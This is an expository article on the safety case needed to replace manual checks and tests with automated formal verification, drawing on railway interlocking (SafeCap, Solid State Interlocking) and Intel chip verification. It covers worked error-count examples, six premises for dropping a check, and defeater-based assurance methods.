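# Using automated verification beside manual checks and tests, or in place of them: what a safety case must show

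## Safety cases, manual checks and automated verification tools

Automated verification is the use of software to check a design, a program or a set of configuration data against stated requirements. Engineers use it for railway signalling, aircraft software and computer chips, where design mistakes can kill people or be very expensive to correct. Traditionally, they have looked for these mistakes by reading the design and testing it. A tool can finish in minutes a check that takes people weeks. Projects often add automated verification while keeping every older check. If a project drops an older check because the tool checks the same things, it changes how it keeps the system safe, and someone must show that the change is acceptable, usually with a safety case.

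A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or a change is acceptably safe. Under the definition in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it holds only for a given application in a given environment. Engineers commonly set it out as claim, argument and evidence, and *MASSC Issue 3*, the Ministry's manual for military aircraft, gives an example. For a railway junction, the claim might be that the points, the movable rails that steer trains between tracks, never shift beneath a train. The argument divides this into smaller claims: the points move only on command, the control program sends the command only when the track over them is empty, and the wiring carries the command to the right set of points. Each smaller claim needs evidence, perhaps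 a test record for one and an inspection report for another.

The Ministry's guidance allows factual, historical and analytical evidence, as well as test results and expert judgment. At a minimum, the evidence must show that the system meets its safety requirements, that those requirements fit the system as built, and that the people in key roles were competent. A verification tool supplies evidence that a design meets its requirements, but not that the requirements were the right ones. The case must also show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. An assessor (a person or body independent of the project) may then judge the case, and for many systems a regulator must approve it.

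### Railway interlocking

An interlocking is the part of a railway signalling system that prevents conflicting train movements. In the earliest interlockings, the levers that worked the points blocked one another mechanically, so a signaller who had set one route could not pull the levers for a conflicting one. Relay circuits later did this electrically, and computers now do it in software. Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*, point out that the signaller used to set the route while a separate machine checked it, whereas a modern interlocking does both at the signaller's request. This leaves fewer safeguards against a mistake by the interlocking's designer or installer. In the fatal Clapham rail crash of 1988, a wiring fault in an interlocking let one train run at speed into the back of another, although the signaller had made no error.

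The most common type of computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines is Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail and two signalling suppliers developed in the 1980s. Every installation runs the same core software with "geographic data" for its own site. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* that this data, despite its name, resembles a program in an ordinary procedural language. The interlocking runs it in an endless loop, reading the state of the track, signals and points, working out a response and sending commands to the equipment. The supplier can argue once that the core software is safe, but the site data is new at every station.

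Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, describe how a route is set at Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. When the signaller requests a route, the interlocking first checks that no other route has reserved the same points or track. It then commands the points to the positions the route needs, checks that the reported positions match, and only then turns the signal at the start of the route green. The conditions for every step come from the site data. To test their verification model, Busard and colleagues planted errors in that data. A wrong locking variable on one set of points meant that the points could move under a running train, and a missing lock on a section of track meant that two trains could meet head-on.

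### How people check a design

A manual check is a competent person's review of a design, program or data set against its requirements. Testing means running the real or simulated system on chosen cases and comparing its behaviour with the requirements. Projects combine the two. In Belgium, the expert who wrote the site data tests that the system responds properly to commands, an independent tester then tries every command and varies each condition that ought to affect it, and the engineer in charge reviews the data. Slides from a tutorial on SafeCap (2019), a proof tool for interlockings, show a longer chain in Britain, with a designer and a checker for the control tables that specify the routes, another designer and checker for the data, a tester, and a "due diligence" checker. Work goes back up the chain for correction.

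Some of the checking is already automatic. In *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models*, Minkowitz describes the process from inside the supplier Alstom, where software verifies the compiled data by diverse means. This establishes only that the data respects the interlocking's operating limits, not that it is safe. To establish safety, Alstom relies on human checkers and on simulated tests, which take a long time to set up and cannot reproduce every exceptional circumstance.

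All of these layers can fail together. On 29 December 2008, a driver waiting at a red signal at Milton Keynes Central saw it turn green while another train was still visible on the line ahead. The new signalling had entered service the day before. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2010) reviewed the industry's inquiry. The data for that signal left out the condition that the relevant track sections be empty. A designer working on the neighbouring interlocking had changed the information passed between the two interlockings, and the designer of this one had not thoroughly understood the consequences. The checker and the tester both missed the omission. Nobody was hurt. RAIB also learned of other data errors at Rugby, Glasgow Central, Peterborough and Shenfield between 2005 and 2009 that had not been noticed until the interlockings were in use. It faulted the industry inquiry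 for ignoring the possible role of automatic tools and for not examining how deeply Network Rail's own safety review panel had looked at the project.

French investigators drew a similar lesson from a 2019 incident at La Milesse, where a high-speed train took a turnout at 165 km/h when the limit was 100 km/h. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports that the investigators recommended the explicit use of verification, testing and formal-proof tools when evaluating how projects validate ETCS data.

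Simulation helps only as far as people use it. In March 2019, two trains collided on a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong during an overnight test of new signalling. Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that one driver was hurt. The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) traced the collision to a programming error that took effect when a standby computer took over. It also found that the contractor had not simulated the system as fully as possible before running trains on it. The site test exposed the error, but only through the collision.

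### How much checking is enough

How much checking a project needs depends on the harm a failure could do. Railways and general industry grade this by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most stringent. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Integrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022) distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. Random failures come from parts that wear out or break, and engineers have established ways to estimate their rate. Systematic failures, which include all software failures, come from mistakes in specification or development and recur whenever the same conditions recur. Nobody can calculate their probability in advance with any accuracy, so a SIL prescribes methods of work. It describes the rigour of the engineering and does not measure the safety achieved, so a system built to SIL 2 may perform as well as expected of SIL 4, or the other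 way round.

The standards nonetheless assign failure rates to the levels. SIL 4 corresponds to 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ unsafe failures per hour, or one in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous running, which is longer than any test campaign. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) instead uses published deployment figures for four types of interlocking and for onboard train-control units, which total about 710 million equipment-hours without an accident. Assuming one accident in that time gives a reassuring accident rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But an unsafe failure need not cause an accident. Short knew of two or three such failures at first hand and found almost no published data on them, so the failure rate itself still has to be inferred.

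Aviation has five design assurance levels, based on the consequences of a software failure for the aircraft, with Level A covering catastrophic failures. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a vendor's introduction to the main standard for airborne software, lists review, testing and analysis as the forms of verification, with analysis used where testing would be inconclusive or where conclusive testing would be too expensive. *AC 20 115D*, a circular on the standard from the US regulator, the FAA, describes the standard's contents as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and evidence that the objectives have been satisfied. In principle, this structure leaves some room for a different activity to meet the same objective.

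### Why a test samples and a proof does not

Some data errors are easy to find. Busard and colleagues expect a review or a simulator test to reveal a missing condition for a green signal, for example. Errors that depend on several actions at once are much harder to find, because there are many more combinations to check. Iliasov and colleagues put the number of states an interlocking could reach at around 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰². A computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10²⁷. Any set of tests is therefore a sample that someone has chosen by judgment.

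Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually done by software, that a model of a design has a stated property in every case the model allows. The relevant properties are safety properties, which are precise statements of what must never happen or must always be true. An example is "no set of points receives a command to move while a train is on it".

Induction can prove such a property without visiting every state. The tool proves that the property holds when the system starts, and that if it holds before any update the program can make, it still holds afterwards. Every reachable state results from a series of these updates, so the property holds in all of them. The number of proofs is the number of properties multiplied by the number of updates. Iliasov and colleagues give typical figures of about 50 properties and 10,000 updates, which makes about half a million small proofs, a manageable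 load for a computer.

Busard and colleagues used another technique, model checking, in which software works out every reachable state and compares these states with the property. For Namêche they wrote 132 properties that must hold in every state and seven more about the order of events. Checking the 132 took less than fifteen minutes. Adding the other seven lengthened the run to a few days, so the team wrote its own algorithms to avoid the delay.

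Lecomte and Germain note that the current European standard for railway software, EN 50716, highly recommends formal methods at every SIL. Its predecessor gave them the weaker rating of "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2. A recommendation to use proof does not permit developers to stop testing.

SYSTRA, the engineering firm that co-developed SafeCap, goes further in its own description, *SafeCap*, and promises "no risk of missing a scenario where the property is violated". That is correct only for the model and the listed properties, and only if the tool itself works. In the Namêche model, every train obeys every signal, signals are only red or green, and level crossings and train speeds are left out, so the proof does not cover a driver who passes a red signal.

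### Missed errors and false alarms

A verification tool can fail to report a real violation (a missed error, or false negative) or report a violation that is not real (a false alarm, or false positive). If the tool is sound, anything it reports as proved is true of the model it analysed.

Soundness rules out only some missed errors. A sound tool can report that every property is proved while an error remains in the data, either because its track plan differs from the real station or because no property covers the signal that is wrong. Soundness must also be established, so standards call for tool qualification, the evidence engineers need before they may trust a tool's output without checking it again.

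False alarms often have less worrying causes. A prover may fail to find a proof of a true statement, and in the logic that Taylor and colleagues use, no single prover can prove every true statement. Their tool treats every failed proof as an error and reports it, so the prover's limits lead to false alarms rather than missed errors. Another cause is the way people write interlocking data. Processing power was once scarce, so the data often tests one condition and relies on it to imply a second. A property that requires an explicit test of both will flag this data even though it is safe.

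When a tool raises a false alarm, an engineer has to spend hours tracing the report and showing that nothing is wrong. When it misses an error, no report prompts anyone to investigate. Iliasov and colleagues therefore treat a serious undetected error as the credible worst case if their tool were to replace manual work. False alarms can still affect safety, because an engineer who has dismissed a long run of them may well dismiss the real alarm that follows. In the extreme case, a tool that flagged every line would miss no errors but would not help engineers find them.

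The harm a missed error does also depends on who examines the data besides the tool. Minkowitz recounts that Network Rail, which manages Britain's main-line infrastructure, required its suppliers to run automatic checks after SSI-based interlockings failed in service. The human checkers and testers stayed, so they may still catch an error that the tool misses. By 2022, Iliasov and colleagues were preparing a safety case for using the tool in place of some of the manual checks and tests.

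## Three degrees of reliance on a verification tool

Two projects can run the same verification tool on the same kind of design and rely on it to very different degrees. How much a project relies on the tool depends on what else would catch an error the tool missed.

In advisory use, the project keeps all its existing checks in full and runs the tool in addition, so any of those checks could still catch an error that the tool misses. In partial replacement, the project drops named manual checks or tests for named properties because the tool covers them. For example, a signalling supplier might stop asking a human checker to confirm that points cannot move under a train, but still have a tester try to move them on a simulator. Fewer checks are then left to catch an error that the tool misses. In full replacement, the tool is the only check left between the designer and service for a class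 of errors, so nothing else would catch an error that it misses.

The degree of reliance can therefore differ between classes of errors within one project. A tool might be the only check on the locking of points while a tester still covers everything to do with signals.

### The ladder for SafeCap

Iliasov and colleagues describe three levels of dependency on SafeCap. Dependency is lowest when the tool is advisory, because the established manual processes stay in place. It is higher if a supplier uses the tool instead of either manual checking or testing, and highest if it replaces both. The criteria for accepting the risk become stricter at each level, so the developers planned to extend their safety case in stages and let each supplier decide which checks to drop. Under the European method for assessing railway changes, the developers judged that advisory use was not a "significant" change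 but that replacing established checks was, and therefore required the full risk assessment.

Even at the highest degree of reliance, some manual checking may remain. *Automated formal verification of railway signalling interlockings* (Iliasov and Taylor, 2019) describes a British process in which the client's due-diligence checker sees the data after the supplier's tester has finished. If the supplier replaced both its own checker and its tester with the tool, the client's checker would still see the data afterwards. How much protection this gives depends on how closely that person examines the data.

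Iliasov and Taylor also estimated the savings from each step. They expected early advisory use to cut costs by 5–10%, rising to 10–20% as the tool checked more principles, in both cases because designers would have less work to redo. With a safety case that let suppliers eliminate checks and tests, they expected savings of 30–50%. These are forecasts by the tool's own developers, made while it was still purely advisory, but they show why a supplier would want to rely on it more.

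### An example with 100 errors

Suppose, for illustration, that a design contains 100 errors, of which 70 are within the tool scope, meaning that they are of kinds the tool can check. The tool finds 99% of those 70. Manual checking, which here means all human review and testing together, finds 90% of each kind of error. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so people are as likely to find an error that the tool missed as any other.

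| Arrangement | Errors left within tool scope | Errors left outside it | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual checks alone | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Advisory use | 0.07 | 3 | 3.07 |
| Manual checks dropped only within tool scope | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| All manual checks dropped | 0.7 | 30 | 30.7 |

In advisory use, the tool misses 1% of the 70 errors within its scope, or 0.7, and people miss a tenth of those, which leaves 0.07. People also miss a tenth of the 30 errors outside its scope, which leaves 3. If the project drops every manual check, all 30 go into service.

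A better tool would hardly improve the last row, since even a perfect one would leave the 30 errors outside its scope. To match people working alone, a tool with a 99% detection rate would need 91 of the 100 errors to be within its scope. Most of the danger in dropping manual checks comes from what the tool never examines, which its detection rate doesn't measure.

Dropping manual checks only within the tool scope looks much safer, because the total is just 0.63 higher than with advisory use and well below the 10 that manual checks leave on their own. However, the errors left within the tool scope rise tenfold, from 0.07 to 0.7. If those errors cause collisions and the other 30 only delay trains, the small rise in the total means a tenfold rise in the errors that cause collisions. For the 70 errors within the tool scope, this arrangement is already full replacement, because the example treats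 all human checks as one. A supplier that dropped its data checker and kept its tester would have a total between 3.07 and 3.7.

The project team must also know which kinds of error the tool cannot find. Suppose the team believes that the tool covers all 70 errors, but 10 of them are of a kind that no property addresses. Because people have stopped looking for those 10, they all remain, and the total rises to 13.6, which is worse than with manual checks alone. Seven such errors would be enough to make it worse.

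This boundary is hard to draw in practice. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeCap's scope as part of the checking that a site's data needs, which is in turn part of the checking that the whole signalling system needs. If the scope is vague, a requirement may go unverified because each side assumes that the other has covered it, or both sides may verify it. Standards also differ between railways and change over time. To deal with this, the developers give each scope a unique name and tag the properties that belong to it.

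SafeCap covered six signalling principles in June 2019, 21 in a paper that Taylor and colleagues presented that October, and 55 by 2022. A supplier that drops checks because it uses such a tool would therefore need to record which version of the property set it relied on.

### Four ways to use formal verification at Intel

Chip designers have faced the same choice for longer. They test mainly by simulation, running a model of the chip on chosen or random inputs. In 2009, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues listed four ways to use formal verification in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. Engineers can apply it to the underlying algorithms, add it as an extra layer of protection, mix it with simulation on the same design, or use it instead of simulation as the main method.

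Engineers verify algorithms before there is an implementation to simulate, when the only other checks are inspection and review. Verification usually adds to those checks, so it is advisory, as is using it as an extra layer. Mixing verification with simulation counts as partial replacement only if it lets engineers drop some simulation. The last option comes closest to full replacement, although Intel kept simulating the whole chip, and those simulations caught two errors that formal verification of one part of the chip had missed.

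Kaivola and colleagues were sceptical of both middle options. They argued that the extra layer brings little visible benefit, because engineers who simulate diligently find most of the errors that way, and simulation gets the credit. The few errors left are in obscure corners of the design that only a thorough and laborious proof effort will reach, so a smaller effort finds nothing new. They allowed one exception, a lighter technique that searches for errors within a limited number of steps and has worked well in targeted areas.

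In the 100-error example, the tool's apparent benefit depends heavily on the order of work. If people check first, they find 90 errors and the tool finds about seven more. If the tool runs first, it finds about 69 and people find about 28. The tool finds ten times as many errors when it runs first, but 3.07 errors remain in either order, so its effect on safety is the same.

A later group at Intel did run its proofs early. *Maximizing Formal ROI through Accelerated IP Verification Sign-off* (Chen, Vallabhapurapu and colleagues, 2022) describes a new design of more than 20 million gates, for which the group used formal verification on most individual blocks and simulation on the design as a whole. The group had found over 200 errors by an early milestone. Another project, which checked a similar, older design by simulation alone, had found 21 by the same point and took several more months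 to find as many. This compares only two designs, but it is good evidence that proof finds errors sooner, and weaker evidence that it finds errors simulation would never have found.

Chen and colleagues also partly confirm the complaint about low returns. On earlier projects, no errors had escaped from the blocks they verified formally, but the overall benefit was small. They attribute this to how few blocks they verified, which is again a matter of scope.

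The argument from cost is weaker where the same properties apply to many designs. *Automated Formal Verification of a Highly-Configurable Register Generator* (2024) describes proofs for a program that generates the register blocks of chips in many configurations. Setting up the proofs took about 80 person-days. Each configuration then took three person-days, compared with 20 by the traditional approach, so the time saved would exceed the setup time by the fifth configuration. Interlockings are similar, since most signalling principles stay the same from one station to the next.

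The premise that diligent simulation finds most errors is harder to test. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Errors clearly survive, but a single one can force a new version, so simulation may still have found nearly all of them. Siemens, which sells verification tools, also lists firmware, power and timing among the causes, and a proof about a chip's logic would not catch many of those problems.

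### Whether mixing saves any simulation

The other objection from Kaivola and colleagues is that partial replacement saves little or no simulation. Engineers who simulate a chip list every interesting situation they can think of, as coverage goals, and run random inputs until they have hit nearly all of them. They expect the random inputs to also exercise situations that nobody thought to list. If a proof settles some of the listed situations, engineers still have to hit those in simulation, because doing so is their evidence that they are reaching the unlisted ones. A team therefore cannot easily shift from one method to the other gradually.

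Intel's earlier Core 2 project is a partial counterexample. The same paper reports that the project reduced testing in the areas that proofs covered, but not by how much.

In *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology for Verification Sign-off*, Li, Chen and colleagues proposed a way round the problem at Intel in 2019. They wrote one plan for a block, with over 400 requirements, and assigned each requirement to whichever method suited it. They used simulation for logic that needs long sequences of steps, and formal verification for control logic, where many things happen at once. They set separate coverage goals for each method and merged the scores. They report a shorter schedule but don't say how much simulation they saved.

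Merged scores solve the record-keeping problem but don't account for situations that nobody listed. Li and colleagues checked another block by formal verification alone, and found only 80% of the errors by proving the properties they had first written. They found the other 20% while working towards full coverage, which showed that some properties were missing and some assumptions ruled out legitimate inputs. So the worry about unlisted situations was justified, although here the team dealt with it without going back to simulation.

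Where only simulation counts towards coverage, proofs can save very little simulation. Liu, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure*, worked on two hardware blocks, one for encryption and one that supplies randomness. After a first round of simulation, 30 of 271 coverage targets remained for the first block and 160 of 2,277 for the second. Proofs showed that 2 of the 30 and 10 of the 160 were impossible to reach, but the rest still had to be hit in simulation. The method used proofs only to rule targets out, so the result does not show how much simulation a proof of the block's behaviour could have saved.

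The objection is strongest when both methods are applied to the same block with the same goals, and weaker when a project divides the work clearly between them, as Chen and colleagues did by giving most blocks to formal verification and the whole design to simulation. Even then, Nenni (2022) reports in *Intel Best Practices for Formal Verification*, the group passed proofs it could not complete to its simulation engineers for special attention. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, still describe simulation as the dominant approach in the industry.

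A signalling checker probably faces a similar problem. Someone who reads a route's data to check its signals also has to read the conditions on its points, and may notice a mistake there without looking for one. Removing the points from the checklist therefore saves little reading, and where it does save reading, the checker loses the chance to notice such mistakes.

### Cases that are hard to classify

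**Designers run the tool early.** Taylor and colleagues recommend running SafeCap before the data reaches independent checkers and testers, so that designers can correct their mistakes first. This use is advisory because every later check remains. In the example, however, people would find about 28 errors instead of 90. A manager who judged them by how many errors they found might conclude that the design no longer needed reviewers, even though 27 of those errors would be ones the tool cannot detect.

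A client's due-diligence run is advisory if the client uses the tool alongside its human checker. If the tool replaces that checker, the use is partial replacement, but reliance is fairly low because the supplier's own checker and tester have already examined the data. Iliasov and Taylor planned this step before any replacement of the supplier's checks. They suggested that tests on data from working interlockings might be enough evidence where dependency is low, but that replacing a supplier's checks would need a dedicated tool, developed and assessed to a specific safety integrity level. If the supplier has already dropped checks because of the same tool, the client's run adds almost nothing, since a second run with the same properties on the same inputs will miss the same errors.

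**A tool that only re-checks changes.** Intel reran its early proofs on later versions of a processor, and on the Core i7 it reran a selection every night and the full set every week. Whether a tool used this way is advisory depends on what people re-check after a change. If they review only the lines that changed, the tool may be the only check on whether the change has made some untouched part unsafe, so for that class of errors it is a full replacement. SafeCap's trials found data in which points were safe only because of conditions elsewhere in the layout, so changing seemingly unrelated data could remove the protection. At Milton Keynes, the trouble began with a change to information from a neighbouring interlocking.

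**When a project calls a tool advisory but shortens its review after a clean report,** the tool has partly replaced manual checking. This is a poor form of partial replacement because nobody has specified which properties may be checked less, and reviewers may also relax about errors outside the tool's scope. In the example, if manual checking caught 80% of errors instead of 90%, the number left would double from 3.07 to 6.14. At about 67%, as many errors would remain as before the project had the tool. Comparing the review plan and reviewers' hours before and after the tool's introduction would show whether its use is still advisory.

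## The argument for dropping a manual check or test

A supplier that adds a verification tool to its existing checks needs only a modest safety argument, because the old argument still holds even if the tool is useless. If the supplier drops a check, it must replace the part of the old argument that relied on it. Suppose a tool has proved from the site's data that points cannot move under a train, and the supplier wants to stop asking a human checker to confirm this. The supplier is then claiming that the interlocking will still be acceptably safe without that check. A clean report from the tool supports this claim only if six premises are true.

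### The six premises

1. *The tool analyses the artefact that will enter service.* The evidence is a record that ties the files the tool read to the files at the site, for example through a matching checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents). A late correction to the data after the tool's last run would defeat this premise. An error in the track plan would too. Iliasov and colleagues report that the vast majority of British plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files, so someone has to turn each one into a form SafeCap can use. This is the only stage of their process that is not automatic.

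2. *The tool's properties express the requirements.* Engineers show this by tracing each relevant clause of the signalling standards to the properties that implement it. A clause with no property defeats the premise, as does a property weaker than its clause. For example, a property might check only one of the two track sections that lie over a set of points.

3. *The tool's assumptions hold on site.* A proof about a set of points takes for granted that the command for those points reaches them and no others. Inspections and wiring tests supply the evidence, and one crossed wire defeats it.

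4. *The tool does not miss violations within its scope.* The evidence includes tool qualification, independent checking of the tool's proofs, and trials on data with known errors. A single confirmed missed error defeats the premise, at least until the developers have found the cause and worked out which other results it affects.

5. *Other work still achieves everything else that the dropped activity achieved.* The best evidence is the supplier's own record of what its checkers have found, sorted by whether the tool would have found it as well. If people checking the points data also kept finding mistakes in the signals, and nobody else would now find those, the premise fails.

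6. *The remaining risk is acceptable, and stays so when the tool, the design or the rules change.* A risk assessment supports the first half of this and a procedure for controlling changes supports the second. Relying on a new version of the tool with evidence from the old one would defeat it.

When the tool is advisory, premise 5 does not apply, and if one of the first four premises fails, the project loses only some of the tool's benefit.

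Replacing a manual check or test requires all six premises to be true. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each premise and the doubts are independent. Confidence that all six are true is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To be 95% confident in all six, the assessor would need to be about 99.1% confident in each. Few people could put an honest figure on premise 5, so this calculation should not be used as a method of assessment. It does show that an excellent prover cannot make up for poor records of which file went to site.

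### The safety case planned for SafeCap

In 2022, Iliasov and colleagues set out their plan for SafeCap's safety case. It follows the European procedure for assessing railway changes, whose first step is to decide whether a change is significant. The developers judged that replacing checks was a significant change, so they next had to define the system, which here means the tool as engineers use it to prepare signalling data. The definition has to cover the system's objectives, functions, boundary, interfaces and environment, along with existing safety measures and assumptions.

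The developers then identify hazards at that boundary and enter them in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the measures that control it. The two main hazards are that the tool misinterprets the site data and that it fails to report a violation properly. Either could let a serious error go unnoticed. The developers must reduce each risk until it is broadly acceptable or as low as reasonably practicable.

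This explicit risk assessment covers only the tool. The developers justify the properties by appeal to a code of practice, showing that each one matches a principle in the accepted signalling standards. They do not try to prove that the principles prevent every collision, a task they call "almost hopeless". Drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals, and some normal movements, such as coupling two trains, depend on the competence of staff. The developers defend the principles by saying that, over about two centuries, experts have reviewed them and railways have used and revised them.

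The separation is useful when a standard changes or a railway abroad wants to use the tool to check its own rules. Engineers can then trace new properties to the new standard without revisiting the argument about the tool.

However, the properties depend on one another. Iliasov and Taylor give the example of a rule that points must not move under a train. The rule produced false alarms when checked by itself, because the site data relied on other rules to keep the points safe. The developers therefore added a supporting statement, that points always line up with any locked overlap (a stretch of track kept clear beyond a signal in case a train overruns it), and had the tool prove it separately. But real sites sometimes have deliberate exceptions to a principle, for instance to let trains shunt back and forth in a siding. If an engineer accepts an exception to the supporting statement, the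 proof about the points may no longer hold at that site.

The plan sets out such dependencies in goal structuring notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which each claim branches into the smaller claims and evidence that support it. The diagram makes the dependencies visible, but someone still has to compare it with each site's list of exceptions.

The plan addresses premise 3 by placing constraints on the people who build the railway. They must install the equipment as the plans show, wire the interlocking's inputs and outputs to match the data, and wire points to move together where the plan shows them doing so. The last constraint matters because the data may contain a test for only one of the route sections that lock a group of points, with the others inferred to be free.

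Premise 5 gets the least attention. It is reasonable to let suppliers decide which checks to drop, since only a supplier knows what else its checkers find. But the developers' case supports only trusting the tool, so a supplier that simply adopted it would still lack an argument that it could do without the checker.

### Extending the case in stages

In 2019, Taylor and colleagues described the planned stages of the safety case. Engineers would first use SafeCap as a secondary check during design, while the team made an initial list of hazards. SafeCap would then become the main formal method on one trial upgrade. For that trial, the team would write a generic application safety case, which covers a whole product line instead of a single site. After that, the team would upgrade the case whenever someone used the tool on a new interlocking system.

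Starting with the advisory stage also lets a supplier gather evidence for replacement. If designers run the tool and correct what it reports before the data reaches the checkers, anything the checkers find is something the tool missed or could not look for. A supplier that records and classifies those findings gets direct evidence on premises 4 and 5. It should collect enough of this evidence before it drops the checkers, because it will get no more afterwards.

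### What happened after 2022

A year later, *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reported that the developers had verified over 60 interlockings and increased the number of properties from 40 to 136 in three years. It still listed the safety case for replacing manual checks as future work. That work would include redeveloping SafeCap to qualify as a T2 tool under the railway software standard EN 50128. T2 is the class for tools that can fail to reveal an error in the software but cannot introduce one. The developers also had to arrange independent verification of the properties and a process for reporting and fixing bugs.

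By then, an industry group led by Network Rail had approved SafeCap for automated verification on British projects. The approval covered a tool that ran alongside the manual checks, so it did not mean the safety case had been accepted.

The same paper lists things that SafeCap will probably never check, including the accuracy of the plans, the wiring, the interlocking's hardware and generic software, and rare site-specific functions that are cheaper to check by hand. No safety case for SafeCap could justify dropping the manual checks on these.

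Other work by the developers strengthens individual premises. Two papers bear on premise 4. *Safety Invariant Verification that Meets Engineers' Expectations* (2022) shows how to list every potential error in advance, so that the developers can tell whether the tool has skipped one. In *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (2025), Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky used Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to formalise how SafeCap derives the statements it must prove. For premises 2 and 6, *Safety Invariant Engineering for Interlocking Verification* (2024) sets out a method for writing properties and retesting them after a revision. No source appears to report that the developers have completed the safety case or that an assessor has accepted it.

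### Published argument patterns

A supplier can also start from an argument pattern, a reusable outline with blanks for the particular tool, property and system. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed such a pattern for justifying formal analysis in certification. Basir, Denney and Fischer instead started from the formal proofs of automatically generated code and derived a safety case from them, which brought out the assumptions and outside dependencies behind the proofs.

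In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai ask why anyone should trust a formal tool's output and whether that output, if trustworthy, is suitable evidence for the claim in hand. Trust corresponds to premise 4, and suitability mostly to premises 2 and 3. Denney and Pai object to the usual practice of citing only the tool's result, because a reviewer then cannot see the reasoning or the assumptions behind it.

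Denney and Pai's example is the autopilot of the Swift, a small unmanned aircraft. The claim is that the software correctly computes a control value for the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, during descent. An engineer first translates the claim into the language of a code-analysis tool called AutoCert. AutoCert works out what must be true at various places in the code, generates statements to prove, and passes them to theorem provers. Denney and Pai's software then turns the output into a new branch of the safety case that shows each step. Where AutoCert cannot break a requirement down any further, the pattern calls for a person to inspect the code. This would help a supplier decide which manual checks to keep, because it shows where the tool's coverage ends.

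The pattern covers only part of what replacement requires. Denney and Pai leave the qualification of the tool to future work. They aimed to add evidence to a safety case, so they had no reason to address premise 5, which concerns what a project loses when it drops an activity. The argument can also grow too large. One SafeCap project in the 2023 paper generated 344,072 statements to prove, and nobody could review an argument with a branch for each. Denney and Pai suggest hiding some of the proof detail, but the reviewer then has to trust that the hidden parts are sound.

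### Looking for reasons the argument is wrong

Patterns help a team argue in favour of a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also requires a systematic search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that a defeater can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence, or the reasoning that connects them. The finished case records the defeaters the team considered and how the team responded to them.

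In the points example, one defeater is that the engineer who entered the track plan may have left out a section of track over the points. The supplier could defeat this doubt by having a second engineer enter the plan separately and comparing the two versions.

Another doubt is that the prover may contain a bug. SafeCap's prover writes out its proofs so that an independent program can check them and catch faulty ones. This check does not catch a statement that the tool should have generated but didn't, so it only reduces the doubt.

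A harder doubt to resolve is that the human checker might have noticed a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Past records can make this less worrying but can't rule it out, so someone has to explicitly accept the residual doubt before the supplier drops the check.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyber attacks. That case claimed that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day. Its original authors had recorded a defeater against the evidence for this claim but hadn't said how they would resolve it. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can eliminate or mitigate it, the case has failed. But Assurance 2.0 gives no threshold for how much doubt is too much. A supplier using it can therefore be required to state its doubt about the missing checker, but must set its own threshold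 for accepting that doubt.

Counting resolved defeaters is not enough to justify dropping a manual check or test either. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Goodenough and colleagues' proposal to write confidence as the number of resolved defeaters beside the total, such as 18|20. The notation does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team that thought of only five defeaters and resolved them all would score 5|5, which looks better than another team's 18|20 even if that team searched much harder. The two unresolved defeaters in 18|20 might also be trivial, or one of them might be a possible collision.

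### Can the authors simply argue for what they want?

A common objection to safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion and look for evidence to support it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The work on its safety case had missed the design flaws responsible. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved in that work had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

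The temptation to accept this argument is strong when dropping the check would save money. SafeCap's developers are writing the safety case themselves, and they expected the largest savings only if it let suppliers drop checks. They say that the "independent checker" who reviews the tracing of properties to standards comes from their own team. In their 2019 trials, the team also planted the twelve errors that SafeCap then found. This is normal during development, and they deserve credit for disclosing it. Still, people who know how a tool works may plant the kinds of error it detects well, so the trial result is weak evidence for premise 4.

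Bloomfield and Rushby would reply by searching for defeaters, and they also hope that software will help people build "countercases", which argue against the original case. Both work better if someone with no stake in the outcome does them. For example, a client could ask its own signalling engineers to try to write data containing a dangerous error that is within the tool's scope but that the tool misses. If the engineers tried hard and failed, the developers' claim would have survived a test that the developers did not design.

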